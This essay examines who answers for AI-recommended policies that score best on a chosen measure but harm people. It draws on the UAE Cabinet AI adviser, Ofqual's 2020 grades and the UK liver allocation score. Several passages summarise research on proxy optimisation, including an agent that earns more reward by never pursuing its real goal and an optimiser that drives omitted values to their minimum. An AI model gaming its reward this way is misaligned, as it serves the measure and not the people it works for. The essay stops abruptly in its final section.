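# Accountability for AI-shaped policy decisions that are statistically optimal but socially harmful

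## What accountability requires, and how AI enters high-level decisions

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score people, divide up budgets and, more recently, advise cabinets and boards on policy. Such a system looks for the option that does best on a measure people have given it. If the measure leaves out something that matters, the winning option can still hurt people. Philosophers, lawyers and scholars of public administration disagree about who then has to answer for the harm: the minister who took the advice, the officials who chose the measure, the company that built the system, or no one. They disagree partly about AI and partly because people use the word "accountability" for anything from bookkeeping to good character.

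### Answering to a forum

Mark Bovens's narrow definition of accountability, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), has become a common starting point, including for work on AI. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts and audit offices are forums, and a superior or a journalist can sometimes be one too.

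Bovens's definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing documents helps a forum, but Bovens does not count it as accountability, because no particular body has to read the documents and ask about them. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because an actor gives an account after the fact. By this definition, a government that releases its AI system's code, or holds hearings before buying a system, has not yet answered to anyone.

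Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor may face consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely passing on information. He still uses the broader word "consequences" so that his definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. A consequence can be a fine, a call for a minister's resignation, ruinous publicity or a veto of the decision. It need not come from the forum that found the fault. An audit office may expose waste and suggest a remedy, after which parliament presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. If any of them does nothing, the finding leads to no consequences.

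Accountability in this sense is different from responsibility. Suppose an official in a housing department enters the wrong income limit in a form, and 3,000 families lose their rent support. He caused the loss, but he may not deserve moral blame if he was following a misleading instruction. The law may require the department to pay the families back, whoever was at fault. The minister had no part in the error and may never have heard of the form, but she still has to explain to parliament how the error got through, and parliament can call for her resignation.

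Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for something she is not responsible for. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a prominent view that accountability requires responsibility. It contrasts this view with Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 study of computerised society, which held that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology caused. Nissenbaum's view fits what ministers do in practice. It also bears on the fear of a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame because a machine shaped the decision. On her view, a forum can demand an explanation before anyone has settled the question of blame.

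An actor can also be accountable to one forum but not to another, so people who disagree about whether it is accountable can both be right. Lechterman cites a finding by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

### What "optimal" means

An *objective* is the quantity that people set a system to maximise or minimise, with the weights and limits they attach to it. It usually contains a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. At a panel in Dubai, the investor Yalda Aoukar gave the example of social media companies, which she said designed for engagement, though "engagement and wellbeing are not always aligned" (*The currency of the future is trust*, WAM, the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, 2026).

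Suppose a health ministry has money for ten clinics and asks an AI system to choose sites so that as many people as possible live within thirty minutes of one. The ministry wants to improve health and is using travel time as a proxy. One plan puts all ten clinics in cities and reaches 400,000 people. Another moves three of them to the mountains and reaches 340,000, including 30,000 who now live hours from any doctor and whom the city plan would not reach. The city plan is still *statistically optimal* because it scores highest on the chosen objective, given the data and the plans the system compared.

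If the ministry counts each of the remote people *w* times, the rival plan scores 310,000 + 30,000*w* and overtakes the city plan once *w* exceeds 3. No data set contains the right value of *w*, so somebody has to choose it, and leaving it at 1 is also a choice.

A decision is *socially harmful* when it causes losses, or breaches rights or shared values, that the objective omits or underweights. The city plan may be both optimal and harmful, and what happens to the minister then depends on the standard her forum applies. If parliament judges her by the number of people within thirty minutes of a clinic, she has done nothing wrong by that standard. Lechterman argues that the main job of accountability is to check conduct against principles people have already settled, and that a theory of accountability cannot supply those principles. A forum that takes its standard from the system's objective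 will therefore miss the harms that the objective leaves out.

### Scores, allocations and advice

AI enters public policy by several routes, which leave harmed people in very different positions. Much of the controversy so far has been about scores for individuals. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) discusses risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing, and algorithms that school districts have used to appraise teachers and inform decisions to fire them. The maker may keep the formula secret, but the person harmed can be identified, and an appeal body can reopen their file.

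Other systems allocate a budget or a service. Police departments use crime predictions to direct patrols, and fire departments use fire predictions to decide which buildings to inspect first. No individual receives a decision about their own case, but outsiders can compare what each district received if the authority releases the figures.

AI systems can also advise on the policy itself, such as whether to pass a bill, where to set an income limit or which programme to cut. The resulting policy affects even people who will never learn that a system had a part in it, and there is no individual file to appeal. A tenant who loses her rent support under a new income limit can complain that the office misread her income. If the office read it correctly, her complaint normally fails, and the limit that hurt her stays in place. Some courts can strike down a law that breaches a constitution, but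 a policy can do a lot of harm without breaching one. Accountability for the policy therefore rests mostly with parliaments, auditors, electorates and whoever appoints the ministers, because they deal with policies as a whole.

Those forums may struggle to establish how much an AI system influenced a decision. A *recommendation* is something a person or body should consider before deciding, whereas an automated decision takes effect without that step. Busuioc concentrates on systems that inform human decisions, which she takes to be the usual case in the public sector. She argues that humans must still answer for these systems, both the providers and the public bodies that adopt them. A forum has to examine how the system reached its output and how that output affected the human decision. A researcher can compare bail scores with rulings across thousands of defendants, but a cabinet decides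 on a particular bill only once. Unless ministers recorded their views before reading the recommendation, it will be very hard to establish what they would have done without it.

### The United Arab Emirates' Cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, now has such a system at the top of its government. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a forerunner in June 2025, the National Artificial Intelligence System, which would sit as an advisory member of the Cabinet and on the boards of federal entities and government companies from January 2026 (*Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, The National, 2025).

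A much larger plan followed on 23 April 2026. The UAE government means to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, systems that can carry out a series of actions without human intervention. WAM's official account, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), says the government will assess ministers on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in doing so and their mastery of AI tools. In May the Cabinet put each minister in charge of a team to carry out the plan in their own ministry, with targets and indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

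On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Adviser System. According to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), 32 specialised assistants analyse the policies, legislation and programmes that come before the Cabinet. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject, link it to practice abroad and to national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of inputs and sources. They also follow up on decisions around the clock. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions.

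The adviser's remit therefore covers more than a single proxy and includes social effects. WAM does not report how the system weighs one kind of impact against another, the *w* in the clinic example. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what "best" means in a given recommendation. The same meeting approved a further system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the adviser, for continuity and speed. That wording could cover anything from preparing papers for signature to something much closer to an automated decision.

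Official statements give little detail about who is accountable for the advice. WAM's description of the adviser lists two core principles, keeping Cabinet business confidential and complying with cybersecurity standards, but names nobody accountable for its recommendations. Nine days later, in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), the agentic AI specialist Mohammed Alketbi stressed that AI would not replace ministerial judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi, an expert in AI policy, said that AI's growing role should come with clear frameworks for transparency, validation and accountability. Both men spoke as participants in a national experts' programme and were not announcing rules. The closest official undertaking is older and concerns a related system for drafting laws. The General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) told government leaders that human legislators would be responsible for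 approving and issuing regulations.

Article 64 of the UAE constitution makes ministers collectively responsible to the President and the Supreme Council, the council of the seven rulers, for carrying out general policy. It also makes each minister personally responsible to them for the activities of his or her ministry. This wording comes from the English text that the Constitute Project publishes as *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2004)*. The article would apply to the minister in the rent-support example, and nothing in it suggests that advice from a machine would excuse her. She could also lose her post, since the President can dismiss ministers on the prime minister's proposal.

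The people a policy harms have a much smaller part. Article 41 lets anyone complain to the authorities, including the courts, about an infringement of constitutional rights, which does not help with harms that infringe none. Article 60 obliges the Cabinet to send draft laws to the Union National Council, a forty-member assembly, but not the advice behind them. Busuioc wants a forum to examine the part the output played in the decision, but Article 61 hides this by making the Cabinet's deliberations secret. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. 24 of 2021* also provides a route to the Federal Supreme Court, but for ministers it covers only criminal cases, which excludes lawful policies that turn out badly. The Supreme Council, or the President on its behalf, must authorise the case, and the proceedings are confidential.

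*'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), in Khaleej Times, reports further controls that Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described in October 2026. No AI agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. The government has ruled out automating about 30 per cent of its services because the risk of error is higher than it will tolerate. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both humans and other agents audit it continuously. These rules suit services such as passport renewal better than they suit an adviser. A recommendation to end a wage subsidy decides nothing by itself, so the livelihood rule as Al Olama stated it would not clearly cover it, however many livelihoods were at stake. The logs look more useful, because if the 32 assistants connect to the control tower, there should be a record of their recommendations that a forum with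 access could ask to see.

On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists its targets. Besides moving half of all operations to agentic AI and training 80,000 federal employees, the government wants to cut the time spent on operations and developing strategies by at least 50 per cent, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90 per cent. The Cabinet also added a section on AI procurement to the federal financial policies. The time target is a proxy, and a ministry could meet it by deliberating less. Under these targets and the April promise to assess ministers on speed, a minister would have a good deal to explain if her ministry adopted AI slowly. It is much less clear what she would have to explain if it adopted AI quickly and followed bad advice.

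Suppose the AI adviser recommends the policy that scores best on everything it measures, the Cabinet adopts it, and the policy causes serious harm that the adviser did not measure. The ministers can report what they decided, but they may not be able to justify a recommendation they did not work out themselves. It is also unclear whether any forum could question the recommendation and impose consequences based on the answer. Who, if anyone, can meet each element of accountability in such a case?

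## How a decision can be optimal by its measure and harmful in effect

Who should answer for a policy that scored best and still hurt people depends partly on how the harm came about. Somebody may have chosen a measure that doesn't serve its purpose. Or the measure may accurately reflect the government's goal, and the people it hurts object to that goal. Some systems do badly even on the measure their makers chose. This section starts with an invented case that uses simple numbers, because almost every choice in it looks like arithmetic.

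### A hundred training places

Suppose an employment ministry has 100 places on a training course and asks an AI system to divide them between a city and a remote region. The ministry sets the system to maximise the total number of exits from unemployment that would not have happened without the course. From past records, the system estimates that each place produces 0.30 such exits in the city and 0.25 in the region.

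| Plan | Exits in the city | Exits in the region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 places in the city | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 70 in the city, 30 in the region | 21 | 7.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 in each | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 |

The all-city plan produces the most exits. Reserving 30 places for the region would mean one and a half fewer exits. A minister might accept that loss to keep the course open there, but she cannot weigh the trade-off if she sees only the all-city plan.

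As in the clinic example, the result depends on a weight *w*, here the weight on each regional exit. The region overtakes the city once *w* is above 1.2. There is a good case for 1, because it treats every unemployed person alike, but also a case for 1.3, because someone who loses a job where there are few employers may stay out of work for longer. Whoever told the system simply to add up the exits chose a weight of 1, perhaps without noticing, and that choice sent all 100 places to the city.

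A committee looking at estimates of 0.30 for the city and 0.25 for the region might give the city somewhat more than half the places. The optimiser gives the city every place, and would do the same if the region's estimate were 0.299, because by these estimates the hundredth city place is worth as much as the first. If the true figures were 0.27 in the city and 0.28 in the region, the region would have lost every place because of errors of only 0.03 in each estimate.

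Using flat estimates means assuming that each additional place produces as many exits as the one before. If the people who are easiest to help come forward first, each additional city place might instead produce 0.001 fewer exits than the last. The city's advantage would then disappear after about 50 places, and the best plan would be an even split. An analyst who assumed constant returns to keep the model simple would have taken 50 places away from the region.

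### How the harm gets in

The ministry wants people in lasting work and uses exits from unemployment as a proxy. But its register also records an exit when someone takes a three-week job or gives up claiming benefits. If short jobs are more common in the city, part of the city's lead does not reflect lasting work. An American health algorithm had a similar flaw because it used the past cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed.

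Optimizing a proxy that is only slightly wrong can still produce behavior far from what was intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which an agent can earn a large reward by reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy adds a reward one-twentieth as large for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The agent earns a higher average reward under the proxy by staying in that intermediate state and never pursuing the goal. An employment office that earned a little credit for every month a person spent in training could make the same mistake by keeping people on courses.

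A short time horizon distorts the measure differently. If the ministry counts exits after six months, a two-year nursing course scores zero, however many nurses it produces. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) lists short-term goals, ignorance and error as separate causes of harm from optimisation. This distinction is useful for accountability because an official who knew about a later harm and left it out has more to explain than one who could not have known.

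Overall figures also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a fraud-detection system assesses 95,000 native speakers and 5,000 recent immigrants. It is right about 98 per cent of the native speakers and 70 per cent of the immigrants, or 96.6 per cent overall. A second system is right about 96 per cent and 90 per cent respectively, or 95.7 per cent overall. An agency that maximises overall accuracy will pick the first system, even though it misjudges 1,500 immigrants and the second would misjudge 500.

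One remedy Nokhiz and colleagues discuss is to penalise harm to outsiders in the objective, much as a carbon tax puts a price on emissions. This can work well for pollution or waiting times, but it works badly for rights. Suppose a benefits office saves £150 whenever it stops a payment without a hearing, and its objective deducts £100 for each hearing it denies. The optimal policy is then to deny every hearing. Raising the penalty to £200 protects claimants only until a hearing costs more than £200. A fixed limit would rule out any plan that denies hearings, however much it saved. Nokhiz and colleagues allow for such limits as well as penalties. Some critics would not use optimisation for such decisions at all.

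Predictions can also change what they predict. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, gives the standard example of a police force that sends more patrols to districts a model marks as high-risk. The extra officers make more arrests, whatever the true crime rate, and the arrests go back into the model as evidence. In the training example, the region's college might lay off its teachers after a year without places. A course there would then produce fewer exits, and the ministry's records would seem to confirm that the region was a poor investment. The ministry would also have no new data from the region to check the old estimate.

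Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should judge a predictive system as a policy intervention, by what happens to people after an institution starts using it. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to those effects. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advice that drew on predictive data raised students' graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Weaker evidence, from an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, suggested that the system had little or no effect.

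### When the objective leaves something out

In each of these mechanisms, the objective does not properly count something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions any such omission leads to disaster. They describe the world by a list of attributes people care about. People are better off when any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A designer gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps optimizing that objective for as long as it can.

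Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the process would not have settled. The ministry's objective omitted the region's share of the training places, which fell to zero for the same reason.

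An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which people's well-being falls below any chosen level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly, this holds when each further improvement in an attribute matters less to people or requires giving up more of everything else. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to bring well-being below that level.

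Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and that none can go below zero. The designers set the system to raise only revenue and engagement. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5, and an auditor who checked then would report a success. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the system continues until each is at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which leaves a total of about 14, less than at the start.

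The theorem assumes that the objective never changes, that optimisation never stops and that the omitted goods can fall a very long way, so it does not cover a single round of 100 training places. Budgets, courts and elections usually interrupt governments before the omitted goods fall that far. A government would be closer to the theorem's conditions if it applied the same objective to every annual budget, or if its ministers had stopped questioning the objective.

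The same model also includes two ways to avoid this harm. One is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that gains on the objective are real gains, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to protect a large set of unlisted attributes. The other is for people to keep revising the objective. This guarantees improvement as long as people choose the attributes that matter most at the time, the machine wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. On this account, a government that uses AI to make policy twice as fast should also review its objectives twice as often.

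### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Pupils in England still needed grades, especially for the A levels that decide university places at 18. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got in each subject and to rank the pupils.

The teachers' estimates were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual therefore had a reason to adjust the grades that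 was unrelated to keeping the averages down.

On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed a similar profile to previous years. The first of the five aims Ofqual set itself was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. It recognised that grading a significant proportion of pupils too low would do far more damage than grading them too high, which was a reason to be lenient across the board. It decided against this, citing Williamson's direction, the credibility of the grades and fairness to pupils in other years, though it did take smaller opportunities to be lenient.

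Ofqual then tested eleven shortlisted statistical models on the 2019 exams, for which it knew the real results. Its main measure was how often a model gave pupils the exact grade they had received. A family of models called Direct Centre Performance did consistently well and was the easiest for the exam boards to run, so Ofqual chose one of these.

For A levels, the chosen model started from a school's grades in a subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose a school has 20 pupils in a subject and the model allots it two A grades. The pupil ranked third gets a B, even if her teachers are sure she would have got an A. Where a school had few pupils in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.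 These tended to be generous, so pupils in small groups could expect higher grades.

The test made the model look more reliable than it was likely to be. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by the marks they had earned in the exam. It named tied marks as the only limitation of this method. But no teacher can rank a class perfectly before the exam, and research that Ofqual cites found a correlation of between 0.76 and 0.85 between teachers' estimates and real grades. Ofqual's benchmark for success was also modest. Even with perfect rankings, the model was tested on whether it came within one grade, which it did for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

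Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of correspondence, includes a message in which the writer warned the government that the model took no account of a school's recent trajectory and would "significantly penalise fast-improving schools". The writer also asked what would happen if many results were lower than teachers had predicted.

When pupils received their results on 13 August 2020, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4 per cent were the same as the estimate or within one grade of it, but a difference of one grade could be enough to miss a university offer. Pupils protested, MPs complained and the government gave way within days. Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) gives 17 August as the date of the decision to award the teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that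 each pupil eventually received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the algorithm cut grades by similar amounts across social groups overall, though the cuts were larger for better-off pupils at A and A* and for poorer pupils at lower grades. These averages don't clearly support the common memory of the affair as an algorithm marking down the poor. They also cannot settle the complaint of an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results, because she objects to her grade depending on her school's history at all.

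Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave too. Williamson stayed in post until September 2021. The officials had chosen the model, but he had asked for the old distribution of grades. Teachers' estimates were so high that any model that kept to that distribution would have had to lower a great many of them.

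### The five-year limit on liver transplants

The UK's system for allocating donated livers has not caused a political crisis, although its decisions are matters of life and death. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre offered them to patients according to need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by the scheme's developers Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two models behind it, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant.

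NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the liver allocation scheme, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival without a transplant. For most patients, NHSBT ranks them by this score and offers the liver first to the patient with the highest.

The scheme's stated goal was to give each liver to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how the five-year limit works against that goal. Without a transplant, a woman of 30 might live for two and a half of the next five years, and a man of 65 for one and a half. With a transplant, each could expect to live for about four and a half of the five. The man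 would score 3 and the woman 2, so he would get the offer. He would get it even if the liver would give her 35 more years and him 12, because the score ignores everything after the fifth year.

The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Over that period, about 85 per cent of patients survive after a transplant, so the half of the score that estimates survival with a new liver differs little between most groups. The score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

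In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected through official channels that a five-year cap underestimates what younger patients gain. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out about the score by accident, then discovered that doctors could not override it and that there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

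The evidence on the scheme as a whole is more favourable than these accounts suggest. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found that it had redirected livers from younger to older patients, that death rates had evened out across the age range, and that short-term deaths on the waiting list had fallen. A health service that judged the scheme only by those deaths could call it a success. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that this is because it assesses need better or because the list is now national.

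The scheme had another fault, unrelated to its goal. If two patients were alike except that one had cancer, the model predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list. This made cancer patients look less urgent, and for most of the first three years they rarely received livers through the score. This probably happened because the developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. A revision in 2022 corrected the bias against cancer patients but left the five-year limit in place.

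The Liver Advisory Group, a committee that meets every six months, is responsible for the score. Its decisions can look very technical. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* reports "unexpected results" from an attempt to update the estimates, and records that in spring 2021 the group agreed to change which years of patient registrations served as the model's baseline. Few patients would guess that such a change could affect their place in the queue. The group could deal with the age problem by collecting longer-term data, or by adding a limit that keeps the ages of recipients in line with what the public thinks fair. This limit would work like the 30 places reserved for the region in the training example.

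### Bad objectives, contested objectives and faulty systems

Critics of these systems often conflate complaints that need different answers. A system may perfectly meet a bad objective, one that the people who set it would reject if they understood its effects. The five-year limit is an example. Its developers wanted to gain years of life but chose a measure that ignores most of the years a young patient stands to gain. Recognizing this mistake doesn't require settling a moral question. Those who chose the measure, and those who kept it after the 2015 warning, have to explain it.

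An objective is contested when the system does what its owners intended and other people reject the intention. If the employment ministry has considered the region and still wants as many exits as possible, better data will not resolve the disagreement. Ofqual's case was largely of this kind. A more accurate model would have given fewer pupils the wrong grade, but it could not have settled whether to protect the value of grades across the years or to give the benefit of the doubt to pupils who could not sit an exam. Parliaments and electorates can judge that kind of choice, and statisticians have no special authority over it. A minister who presents it as a technical matter is avoiding a question they ought to answer.

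Other systems are inaccurate or unlawful. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which American hospitals use to spot patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospital patients and still missed 67 per cent of those who had sepsis. Australia's Robodebt scheme crudely averaged incomes to demand welfare repayments that the law did not allow. Such cases are not hard trade-offs between efficiency and fairness, since a hospital or welfare agency gains nothing legitimate from a system that does not work or that breaks the law.

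One system can attract all three complaints. The liver score had a faulty model for cancer patients and a time limit that defeated the score's purpose. Even without these flaws, it would rest on the contested view that livers should go wherever they add the most years of life. Trivedi's patients thought it unfair to put people who had been ill since childhood behind older people whose illness more often came from drinking. The 2022 revision addressed only the complaint about cancer. A parliamentary committee told only that the NHS had found and fixed an error in the score could easily conclude that it had no more questions to ask.

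## The position that no one can fairly be held accountable

Some philosophers think that even a thorough inquiry into certain harms would find no one who could fairly be blamed. They reason that people deserve blame only for what they could control and could have foreseen, and that a learning system weakens both conditions for everyone involved. Its designers do not write the rules it ends up using, the officials who run it cannot fully check those rules, and the minister who acts on its output usually knows less than either group. If the system itself cannot deserve blame, then no one deserves blame for some of the resulting harms.

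### Lifts and killer robots

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with devices that do not learn. A manual describes what the device will do, and anyone who uses it as directed takes on responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

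Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from traffic to keep waiting times down. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but that proof cannot be used to predict what the lifts will do on a particular morning. The lifts can only learn by trying things that sometimes fail. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for the delay.

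Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they took proper care and warned the army of the weapon's limits. The more the weapon learns and decides for itself, the more the programmers resemble parents, who are not responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft into action but did not choose its target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

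Both philosophers think the people in charge must address this lack of accountability. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with the harm they cause.

A cabinet might reply that its AI adviser only makes recommendations. Sparrow considers a similar case, in which a fighter pilot decides when to fire but relies on a computer to turn radar data into icons marking friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for what follows. Ministers reading an AI system's assessment of a bill depend on it similarly, although they have more time than a pilot and can ask for more information.

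### Four gaps in one budget

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes. A hypothetical budget can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a minister for social affairs asks an AI system to divide her budget in the way that prevents the most hospital admissions. A company has trained the system on ten years of health records, which contain nothing about patients' relatives. The system recommends merging 60 day centres for people with dementia into 25 larger ones and spending the savings on preventing falls at home. The minister adopts the plan, which prevents 4,000 admissions a year, as predicted. But many patients cannot manage the longer journey, and 2,000 relatives give up work to look after them.

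The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. Blame depends on what people intended, knew or could control. The minister did not intend the harm, and nobody warned her of it. The analysts predicted admissions correctly, and the company built what the ministry ordered. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation.

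The *moral accountability gap* concerns the explanations that people ordinarily owe each other. If a man who has left his job to care for his wife asks why the local centre was closed, the minister who closed it can tell him that the plan scored highest, but she does not know what in the records led the system to prefer it. A doctor who relies on a computer's diagnosis may also be unable to explain it to her patient.

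A *public accountability gap* exists when a parliament or another forum cannot get an explanation. Its causes are partly organisational. Officials who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion over their cases, but digital systems have moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies that may not want to disclose how their products work. Parliament can summon the minister, but a contractor it doesn't know about may have decided which records to use.

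The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who ought to prevent it do not see that as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. An analyst may believe that her duty ends with an accurate forecast. The minister may know that she should ask who loses from the plan but feel pressure to adopt it quickly, especially if, as in the UAE, her government assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt AI.

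Only the culpability gap bears directly on whether blame would be fair. If the minister cannot explain her budget, parliament may well criticise her for that, since nobody forced her to adopt a plan she could not explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject Matthias's view that the problem is new and intractable, which they call "fatalism". Bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, and the two philosophers think better-designed arrangements of people and machines could address all four gaps.

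### Many hands, and the choices made upstream

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the bureaucratic version of this problem "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In the day-centre case, a health agency collected the records, an analyst selected from them, a contractor trained the model, a budget official wrote the objective and the minister signed.

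Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) explains why the obvious answers are unsatisfactory. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm. Blaming only the organisation treats the official who raised concerns about families the same as the one who ignored them. The essay also concedes that even after a forum has blamed each person for their own part, the damage may far exceed the sum of those parts, which supports the view that no one can fairly be held accountable for some harm.

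But Thompson also thinks that forums give up on individuals too early. His *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge the officials who made the key decisions. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. When an inquiry blames nobody, its members may have had political reasons for not judging individuals.

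Governments often try to keep people responsible for AI-shaped decisions by having an official review a system's outputs. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management, calls reliance on such reviews the "oversight fallacy". He argues that the people who matter most have already settled the objective, the data and the acceptable trade-offs before the review begins, and that the official expected to answer for their work may be unable to see any of these choices.

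Santoro's example is an invented city that uses one AI platform to coordinate its traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budget. Encouraged by early gains, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols increase in areas with more recorded incidents, which produces more records. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform made its trade-offs. Residents complain to elected politicians long after the important choices were made.

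This is a good reason not to put all the blame on the reviewer, but not to blame nobody, because people also made the earlier choices, including letting the platform set objectives. Santoro himself wants to move accountability to that stage. He counts failing to decide how to weigh equity against efficiency as a political error, the kind that elected politicians are there to answer for.

### The defence that the advice was the best available

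When a system malfunctions, a minister who relied on it has to explain why. She has a better defence if the system did exactly what its designers intended, because she can say that she followed the best advice available, as any careful minister would have done.

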